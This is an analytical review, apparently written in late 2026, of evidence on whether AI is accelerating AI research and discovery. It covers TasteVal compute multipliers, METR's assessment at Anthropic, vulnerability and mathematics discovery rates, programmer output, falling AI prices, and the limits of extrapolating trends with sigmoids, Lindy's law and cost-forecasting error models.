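The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and every 3 months after that. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was probably better than the best experts. Each of its runs cost about $280, compared with $9,100 for an expert's.

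The models' final scores showed no clear acceleration, doubling about every 14.6 months throughout. The acceleration was in how much computing time the models saved. Both findings can be true because the last part of a research project often brings small gains. Suppose an expert's score rises from 99 to 100 in the final 20 hours. A model that reaches 100 after 20 hours has a compute multiplier of 2, even if it finishes at only 101. Saving computing time is still valuable to a company that is short of chips.

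The problems were also easier to work on than much real research, because models could quickly find out how well each idea worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the compute multipliers of two models fell by similar proportions, roughly half. This gave no sign that progress was slower under these conditions, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

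Models still had weaknesses as scientists. The best experts began by repeating an experiment to see how much the results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did so. In a sample of 540 submissions from 18 models, Jaffe and Sherburn found many new combinations of known methods but no entirely new component. The experts' submissions contained none either, so this doesn't show that the models lag behind people on these problems. But progress may slow once further gains require more original ideas.

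Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The model's probability that better choice of experiments alone would be enough for runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this as a naive extrapolation. It assumes that large research projects improve at the same rate as problems that fit on one chip.

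### What METR found at Anthropic

TasteVal shows only that AI could speed up research. The most direct evidence of whether it has is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment and did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

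Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said a figure of 1.3 times or 3 times would not have been surprising.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty about the models' scores but not about how to analyse them, and METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

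METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in pace by October 2026, but that other factors had played a large role in late 2025. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the cause. One told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to program, but that they now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

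Readers cannot check most of these judgements because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR also reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Even the full evidence would not have settled the matter, because METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

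Anthropic's estimates were not far from METR's. In August it reported publicly that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

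### One lasting change or a single jump?

Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could also argue from the AECI scores that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Todd had suggested in the spring that Mythos might have been trained with an unusually large amount of compute, since it cost about five times as much to use as earlier models. A company cannot increase training compute that much with every model.

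The unreleased models that METR included make a single jump less likely, because they continue the faster trend. But dprkay redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep also fits well. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to benefit from Mythos gives a slope about 1.7 times as steep. A jump would need its own explanation, because METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster. dprkay thinks the pace may have doubled only recently, after being about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026, but warns that the pattern could be noise.

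### Did reasoning training reach Anthropic late?

A different objection concerns why Anthropic's pace of progress doubled. nostalgebraist accepts the doubling but suspects that it came from reasoning training, which probably had the same effect at OpenAI in 2024, a year or so earlier. On this view, the industry's ECI record began rising faster in 2024 because OpenAI's models started improving faster and took the lead. Anthropic's initial rate was slightly higher than OpenAI's, so it caught up after its own pace increased.

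Each company's pace of progress has doubled once, and OpenAI's doubled before coding agents were good enough to help much. If AI's help with research had doubled the pace again, on top of the gains from reasoning, the industry's record would now be rising four times as fast as it did before 2024.

TasteVal suggests that AI's judgement played little part when Anthropic's progress first sped up. On the four problems that Jaffe and Sherburn tested with and without a scoring method, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a compute multiplier of only 0.14 in the normal version, meaning an expert could have matched its results with about a seventh of the compute. Opus 4.5 could still save researchers time by writing code, but it was poor at judging what they should try. METR also thinks that factors other than AI mattered a great deal at that point.

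So nostalgebraist may be right about how the acceleration began, and METR may be right about what has kept it going. Both explanations predict the doubling that has already happened, but they predict different results for other measurements.

| Measurement | If reasoning training arrived late | If AI is speeding up research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining loss | Keeps falling at its old pace | Falls faster |
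| OpenAI's capability scores | Speed up only once, in 2024 | Speed up again as its agents improve |
| Anthropic's capability scores | Slow down when reinforcement learning can no longer grow quickly | Keep up the faster pace, or speed up further |

Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so the apparently faster fall in Anthropic's loss in 2026 suggests that reasoning training is not the whole explanation. But better data or larger models could have lowered the loss without help from AI.

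OpenAI's capability scores so far support nostalgebraist's view. The company's researchers have had strong coding agents since late 2025, yet its scores show no second break like Anthropic's. That could be because OpenAI was still recovering from its two-year pretraining stall, or because its models have helped researchers less. A second break at OpenAI, without a matching increase in compute, would be good evidence for the feedback argument.

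Anthropic's latest scores do not yet distinguish between the two explanations. Lifland (2026) notes in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that an internal model scored 186.3 on AECI, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A commenter calculates that the internal model's score is close to what Anthropic's recent pace would predict. At about 29 points a year, the slope that dprkay reads from METR's graph, the gap between the two models equals just under three months of progress.

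Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing how much compute it used for reinforcement learning each quarter since 2024. A steep rise in late 2025 would support nostalgebraist's view. If that growth has since slowed while the models have kept improving just as fast, something else must be sustaining the pace, and help from AI would be a leading candidate.

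## Does the change of pace show up outside tests?

If AI is speeding up research inside the laboratories, it may also be speeding up work that outsiders can count. METR tested for this in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (14 August 2026). It collected all the public records of discoveries it could find and looked for a change in slope around January 2026, which it chose as a plausible date for AI's effects to appear. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

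### Software vulnerabilities

The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. The table shows METR's counts for four makers of widely used software. The rates assume that the rest of 2026 matches the part METR counted.

| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
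| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1% |

Flaws credited to AI account for little of the rise at Firefox and Microsoft. Even without them, Firefox's rate would be about 2.5 times that of 2025. Some people probably used AI without saying so. METR also suggests that fear of AI-equipped attackers led companies to spend more on ordinary searches.

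Serious flaws increased too, though METR found that they generally rose less than minor ones. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 flaws of high or critical severity that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026. That was roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding such flaws.

Attacks have not increased nearly as much as disclosed vulnerabilities. The security firm VulnCheck found that the number of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited grew by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number disclosed grew by 45%. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* reports that polls in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Attackers often exploit a flaw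 months or years after its disclosure, so the harm may still come. But defenders can also repair the flaws they find, in which case faster discovery would make people safer.

### Mathematical discoveries

METR found a smaller and less certain acceleration in mathematics. On arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, monthly submissions in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. The monthly average for 2025 was 368, so the whole increase came within about six months. But papers vary enormously in importance, and AI makes them easier to write whether or not they contain a valuable result.

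Lists of open problems provide a better check, because mathematicians chose the problems before anyone solved them. METR counted 101 entries on a list by the mathematician Ben Green, and 13 of them have solutions dated between 2019 and 2025, slightly fewer than two a year. In the eight months after Green revised the list in December 2025, people and AI systems solved two more problems and half of another. Even if the half-solved problem counts in full, the old rate would produce three or more solutions in eight months about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of a faster pace. On a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, the latest recorded solution dates from 2024.

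The much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős shows solutions speeding up in 2024 and again in 2026. AI played a large part in the second speedup, but METR cannot explain the first. METR also had to infer when problems were solved from papers' publication years, which the list's maintainer advises against.

METR's counts do not include two famous results from August and September 2026. In August, Anthropic reported that a staff member with no mathematical training had asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts that the model did not prove the hypothesis but did prove that more than 66% of the relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis puts them, up from about 42%. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes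 problem in 88 hours by showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI then said the same model had solved more than 100 other open problems.

The Navier–Stokes problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Mathematicians solved only one of them over the next 26 years. At that rate, the chance of one of them being solved in any given three months is about one in 100, so the Navier–Stokes result is some evidence that the pace has risen. OpenAI's other solutions would be stronger evidence, but the company had not yet published them when it announced them in September.

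A handful of striking results cannot show how much the pace rose or whether it will stay high. Companies announce their successes but seldom say how many problems they tried. They also choose when to publish, so solutions found over many months can appear on the same day. Results also depend on spending as well as ability. The Navier–Stokes run used about 130 billion output tokens, which would have cost a customer at least several million dollars, according to one outside estimate. Nobody knows what earlier models would have achieved with that budget.

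To measure the rate, researchers would need a fixed list of problems, a record of every attempt, and the same budget for each model. *AI in math* describes a benchmark of this kind that Epoch AI announced in September. It contains 68 significant Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, and a model has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. Results from several generations of models would be better evidence of the pace than another famous proof.

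### Optimisation records

METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, the search for faster or more efficient methods. Measured on fixed hardware, the chess program Stockfish has gained around 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and that rate has not increased. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, became 9% to 13% faster with each yearly version from 2022 to 2024, but only 0.6% faster in 2025. An AI system set the latest accepted record in a contest to train a small image classifier quickly, cutting the previous record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but improvements of that size are not unusual in the contest.

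METR was puzzled by this, because researchers had reported in January 2026 that a simple and cheap AI method beat the record on all five optimisation problems they tried. One possible reason is money, since Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, whereas few people would pay much for a slightly better chess program. Another is that AI companies have good reason to keep better training methods secret. Anthropic also limits how much its public models help with building frontier models.

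The records may also be a poor place to look for a change of pace, because people have competed over them for years and have already found the easy improvements. A search of old software can still turn up flaws that nobody had looked for, so some of the surge in discovered vulnerabilities may be a backlog that will run out.

### What happened to programmers' output?

Programmers took up AI earlier than most other workers, so effects on output should appear among them first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's monthly number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes). The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use.

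Developers' output rose by about 12% when they began to use AI, then kept growing as they used it more, and had roughly doubled by the tenth month. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests were larger than earlier ones, and the share that developers later reversed did not rise.

Each code reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and increasingly approved them without comment. Because developers chose when to start using AI, He and colleagues cannot say exactly how much of the increase it caused. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case.

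A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), shows that gains shrink as work gets closer to a finished product. It compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

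| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files edited | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Code completion raised releases by 10%, and agents working alongside the developer raised them by another 20%. Together, these account for about all of the 30% increase, which suggests that agents working alone had so far added very little finished software.

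Users saw even less change. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of the four large marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them. A growing share of the new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

The studies differ on whether each new model brought a visible jump. At the company, AI users did not clearly gain more after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, even though many programmers remember Opus 4.5 as a leap. On GitHub, the effects of AI followed the timing of major model launches. The company's records don't show which model a developer was using, which could hide a jump. A large organisation may also take months to turn a better model into accepted code.

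### Scientific papers

In June 2026, scientific papers showed little sign of a faster pace of research. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) analysed arXiv records from the past 20 years and the full text of about 70,000 papers. The number of papers about AI had more than quadrupled in a few years, but other subjects showed at most a slight, recent acceleration. Papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before.

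Brand also had AI models look for mistakes in 4,800 proofs. If mathematicians were using AI to check their work, recent proofs should contain fewer mistakes that an AI could find. But the error rate in 2025 was, if anything, higher than in earlier years, and some of the mistakes were simple algebra. Brand concluded that slow adoption might be the biggest obstacle.

Adoption then rose quickly. The share of mathematics papers on arXiv that acknowledge using AI went from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI, though only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. In June, the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham argued that AI had not caused an explosion of economics papers. By September, his *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (2026) reported substantial growth in working papers and estimated that between a quarter and a half of them contained AI writing.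 Submissions to journals and conferences had risen less.

So Brand's finding may have come a few months too early. But the newer figures mostly count papers and the use of AI, and neither shows that scientists are learning more about the world.

### The falling price of a fixed ability

The price of AI has changed much faster than most of these measures of output. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. On average, that price fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for $0.0004 a question.

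The price of an ability falls fastest when it is new, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, the price is falling 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to offer an ability can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

Other methods give slower price declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the posted prices of thousands of models for quality and found that the adjusted prices fell by about half each year. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed Zhu's estimate a great deal.

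Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling. A task costs the price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. If the price of a token halves but a reasoning model writes twice as many, the customer pays the same. Zhu's finding is compatible with Roodman and Bye's result, because they looked at the cost of the cheapest model that meets a fixed standard, while many customers keep moving to models that do more. Real work also involves failed attempts and human checking, which may not get cheaper at the same rate.

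Lower prices can increase use even if the best models stop improving. Checking a million documents at 30 cents each costs $300,000, which few organisations would pay for a routine job. At $0.0004 each, it costs $400.

Cheaper attempts also make an unreliable model more useful. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a program one time in ten, and a test can confirm each discovery. If the attempts are independent, 22 of them give a 90% chance of at least one success. At $10 each, the 22 attempts cost $220, but after a 13-fold fall in price they cost about $17. This approach works well for finding vulnerabilities and writing computer-checked proofs, because an automatic check can reject the failures.

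### Why effects arrive late or all at once

Even when a model can do a job cheaply, people take time to learn to use it and to change how they work. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI more than doubled in Epoch AI's polls, which suggests that the habit is still spreading. The slow rise at the software company shows that output can lag even where everyone has access to the tools.

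Bottlenecks limit the effect for longer. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AI system AlphaEvolve had made one important operation in training its Gemini models 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1%. The operation must have taken about 5% of that time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that.

Demirer and colleagues measure the strength of such bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. Their estimate for AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which is low. In a simple case with one stage of work and equal weights, output is then:

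Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is what AI produces and H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Making A infinite raises output by only 26%, because the work still requires human effort. If A doubled and people also became twice as productive at reviewing and releasing software, output would double.

Research may be meeting the same limit. Gusev and Bernal Neira set groups of AI agents to work on optimisation theory and physical science without giving them any ideas. Within weeks, the agents had written more than the two could review in months. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but other scientists have little reason to rely on the rest until someone checks it. AI may ease this bottleneck by reviewing its own results, most easily in mathematics, where a program can check each step of a formal proof.

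Effects can also jump ahead of capability when many tasks become possible at about the same time. A small gain in ability can make a whole group of problems solvable, just as a small gain in reliability per step can let a model finish a much longer task. Suppose the difficulty of 1,000 open problems follows a bell curve, and AI's ability rises by one standard deviation every year.

| Year | Problems solved so far | Solved that year |
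|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 23 | 22 |
| 3 | 159 | 136 |
| 4 | 500 | 341 |
| 5 | 841 | 341 |
| 6 | 977 | 136 |

Ability rises at a constant pace, yet discoveries increase sixfold between the second year and the third, then fall by more than half in the final year. The real figures could follow a similar path. The ECI has risen at a nearly constant rate since late 2024, but the surge in discovered vulnerabilities came only in 2026, after models had become good enough to find them and companies had begun paying for the search.

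## How far ahead can a trend in AI be extrapolated?

The running total of solved problems in that example follows a sigmoid that flattens at 1,000. Someone who knew only the first three totals, 1, 23 and 159, could not have worked out where the total would level off. AI forecasters have the same difficulty because nobody knows whether capability has a ceiling or how high it would be.

### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

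A simple sigmoid that starts at 1 and at first doubles every period has this formula:

K/(1 + (K − 1)2⁻ᵗ)

Here K is the ceiling and t is the number of periods. While t is small, K almost cancels out and leaves 2ᵗ, an ordinary exponential.

| Periods | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |
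| 15 | 99.7 | 970 | 32,768 |

After three periods the two sigmoids differ by only 6%, although one will end up ten times as high as the other. Measurements of AI are far too imprecise to detect such a difference. The top of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 times the bottom. Understanding AI quotes David Rein of METR on this result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

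A sigmoid's inflection point is where its yearly gains begin to shrink. In this formula, it comes at half the ceiling, after 6.6 doubling periods for a ceiling of 100 and 10 for a ceiling of 1,000. A tenfold error in the estimated ceiling therefore shifts the predicted inflection point by only 3.3 doubling periods, or about a year if each lasts 3.6 months.

### A forecast that AI would level off

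Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data fitted a plateau at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of the 15 record-setting models in METR's data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so on this curve the slowdown had already begun.

METR had also tried a sigmoid, but its inflection was far in the future. The results differ partly because the two fits count errors differently. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, so the same percentage error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the time horizon itself. A 10% error on a 200-minute time horizon is 20 minutes, which adds 400 to the total, while a 100% error on a 5-minute time horizon adds only 25. The newest few models,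 which have the longest time horizons, therefore largely determine the shape of the curve.

Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they had chosen the sigmoid to minimise that error, and they acknowledge that the comparison is not fair. They also measured the fit on the same models they had used to draw the curve, whereas Epoch AI judged its curves by how well they predicted later models.

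Evidence against the simple sigmoid was available before Ge and colleagues published it. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection, with a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. A sigmoid's inflection comes at half its ceiling, so a curve that passes close to GPT-5 cannot rise much above 4.6 hours. METR puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.9 hours. METR first published a result for that model in December 2025, according to its list of updates, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but Ge and colleagues did not include it.

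Their main forecast came from a more elaborate model, in which a time horizon is the product of two parts:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base part represents what a model can do without reasoning training, and the reasoning part is zero for models that lack it. Each part follows its own sigmoid, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Because the parts multiply, rapid growth in one can hide a plateau in the other. Ge and colleagues estimated that the base part passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the reasoning part would pass its own in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

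They also proved how the product of several sigmoids grows when their inflection points are evenly spaced. With three sigmoids, the product grows about 20-fold per unit of time at first, about 7-fold after one flattens, and 2.7-fold after two do, then stops growing. Growth can therefore outlast any single technology, but in this proof it can only slow down, because all three sigmoids are growing from the start. A speed-up like the one in 2024 requires a new component to arrive later, as reasoning does in the model they fitted.

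Later models went past the predicted plateau. The forecast multiplied two sigmoids, both of which were supposed to have passed their inflection points by July 2026. A sigmoid can at most double after its inflection point, so the product could rise at most fourfold from there. Extending METR's seven-month doubling trend from GPT-5 gives a task length of just under seven hours for that month, which puts the plateau below about 28 hours. By September, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about 40 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then.

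The old exponential, which doubles every seven months, also implied too low a time horizon for May: less than six hours, when METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A faster exponential fits the results better than either curve.

Ge and colleagues' date for the base plateau was reasonable at the time, since laboratories were reporting disappointing gains from pretraining. They did not foresee that OpenAI's pretraining loss would start falling quickly again in 2026. They had said that growth would end only if breakthroughs stopped, and they left others to judge how likely another breakthrough was. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, has the firmer subtitle *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its stated aim is still to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. They were right about that, because a good fit to past data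 cannot rule out a plateau.

### Plateaus that forecasters saw too early

The blogger Scott Alexander responded in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that no exponential lasts for ever, but argues that there is no reason to expect growth to flatten just when someone analyses it. He ranks three premature forecasts of a plateau and puts Ge and colleagues' first.

The second example is solar power. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly predicted that yearly installations would level off, but they kept growing. The third is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. Each new projection showed the decline slowing soon, but in country after country it continued, although it may recently have stopped in South Korea.

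Aircraft speed is the essay's example of a trend that flattened. The record rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each improved until it neared its limits, and then a better one replaced it. Ramjets reached about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for anything faster.

Alexander's three examples of failed forecasts show that forecasters can make the same mistake for years, even as new data keep contradicting them. The examples cannot show how often forecasts of a plateau are wrong, because he chose them for having failed.

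### The Lindy rule

For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, which predicts that something will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. For example, a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago will probably erupt again soon, but one that has been quiet for 100,000 years probably won't erupt in the next hour.

The arithmetic assumes that we observe the trend at a random moment in its life. Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, which made the trend seven years old in 2026. If it ends within two years, it will have lasted less than nine years, and more than 7/9 of its life is already over. The chance of observing it that late is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. In general, a trend that has lasted *a* years has a chance of *r*/(*a* + *r*) of ending within *r* years. This chance reaches 50% when *r* equals *a*, so the median forecast for the AI trend is seven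 more years.

The result depends heavily on the starting date.

| Trend starts in | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 36% | 53% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 71% | 83% |

Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible start. But the essay defines the rule as a forecast of when a trend will next change shape, based on the time since its last change. The ECI and time horizon trends both accelerated in 2024, so there is a good case for using the last row. The next change could also be another acceleration, so even if the chance of a change within two years is 50%, the chance of a slowdown is lower.

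The rule also assumes that the lifetimes of trends follow a particular Pareto distribution. Under this distribution, a trend's risk of ending in the coming year is about one divided by its age, so the risk falls as the trend gets older. Doubling the risk at every age would raise the 22% to 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and halving it would lower the figure to 12%. Alexander admits to not knowing what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI. The assumption that we ask at a random moment is also doubtful, because people tend to ask how long a trend will last just after it has become impressive.

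Aircraft speed shows how the rule can fail. The current speed record for a jet aircraft was set in 1976, after speeds had been rising for about 70 years. Under the rule, the chance of the trend ending within the next two years would have been about 3%. One unlikely event doesn't disprove the rule, but an engineer who knew the limits of the engines and an economist who knew the budgets could have made a better estimate.

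The aircraft record also combined several successive processes, and AI progress may do the same. Larger pretraining runs drove much of it until 2024, and reasoning training has been important since. If each method works for three years, and there is an 80% chance each time that a successor is ready, the trend has a 51% chance of continuing through the next three changes of method, however long it has already lasted. Forecasting it therefore requires knowing how close the current method is to its limit and what might replace it, neither of which can be inferred from the trend's age.

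Alexander concludes that anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level must either present a model of AI progress or explain why they reject Lindy's law. That is fair, but people who extrapolate the trend for decades have the same obligation. Under Lindy's law, the trend is more likely than not to change within ten years, even if it is dated from 2019.

### How errors grow with distance

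*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested extrapolation more systematically, using the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. For each past date, it took the average rate of change over the previous five years and projected it up to 20 years ahead. It then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

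They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. A lucky or unlucky year moves the starting point for every later year, so shocks add up instead of cancelling out. The variance of the forecast error (its typical squared size) then grows roughly as:

τ + τ²/m

τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes. Both terms are measured in units of the variance of a single year's shock. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from not knowing the true drift, since a small error in the estimated drift adds to the forecast error every year.

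Suppose an AI capability has doubled three times a year on average for seven years, and growth in a given year is typically one doubling above or below that average. These invented figures illustrate how quickly forecast errors grow.

| Years ahead | Variance from future shocks | Variance from the uncertain slope | Typical error in doublings | Typical error as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 |
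| 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 14.3 | 4.9 | 30 |

The five-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of eight, which is only about a year's progress at three doublings a year. When a trend is this fast, forecasters can be far off about its level on a given date but roughly right about when it will reach a given level.

The two sources of variance are equal when τ equals m, that is, when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the slope is the larger source. In practice the errors are somewhat larger than the table implies. Farmer and Lafond found that above-average years tend to follow one another, which roughly doubled the average squared error.

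Farmer and Lafond use solar panels as an example. Over 33 years of data, panel prices fell about 10% a year, reaching $0.82 per watt in 2013, and yearly deviations from that trend were typically about 15%. Extending the trend to 2030 gives a price of about $0.15 per watt, with a 95% range of roughly $0.02 to $1.20. Even after three decades of decline, they put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. If good years did not tend to cluster, the chance would have been 1% or 2%.

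Some trends in these data changed direction, but not often or sharply enough to make extrapolation useless. Over long periods, progress was on average slightly slower than forecast, though the difference was not statistically clear for forecasts of up to 11 years. Extending the trend line was therefore a little too optimistic, the opposite of the mistake in Alexander's examples.

Farmer and Lafond also selected their technologies with hindsight. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. An investor in 1960 could not have known that nuclear power's costs would not fall, so forecast errors for a new technology are probably larger than the ones they found.

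Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved with longer records, up to the 16 years they tested in detail. In AI, relying on the longer record would have meant using the seven-month doubling time since 2019, which turned out to be too slow. But the faster trend since 2024 provides only two yearly changes, and their full formula requires at least four.

Their method also assumes that the unit of measurement means the same thing at every scale. This is roughly true of dollars per watt but may not be true of hours of human work. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months for another seven years, they would rise from 40 hours to about 200,000 years of full-time work, and no person has ever done a task that long. Cotra points out that people rarely do a year-long project as one piece of work, because they can divide it into parts that take weeks. Once AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of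 them might be able to handle projects of almost any size. Measured time horizons would then rise sharply without a comparable increase in ability. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

### How well did forecasters do?

Forecasters predicted AI's 2025 benchmark scores more accurately than its revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median predictions of 421 people with the results. Most were junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to be able to do every human job better and more cheaply by 2030. In the table, a RE-Bench score of 1 matches a human expert.

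| Benchmark | Best score at the start of 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

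The largest error was on Cybench. Some forecasters had judged by how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, because these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters knew roughly where the ceiling was but not when models would reach it. They predicted nearly 90%, reasoning that scores climb quickly in the steep middle part of a sigmoid.

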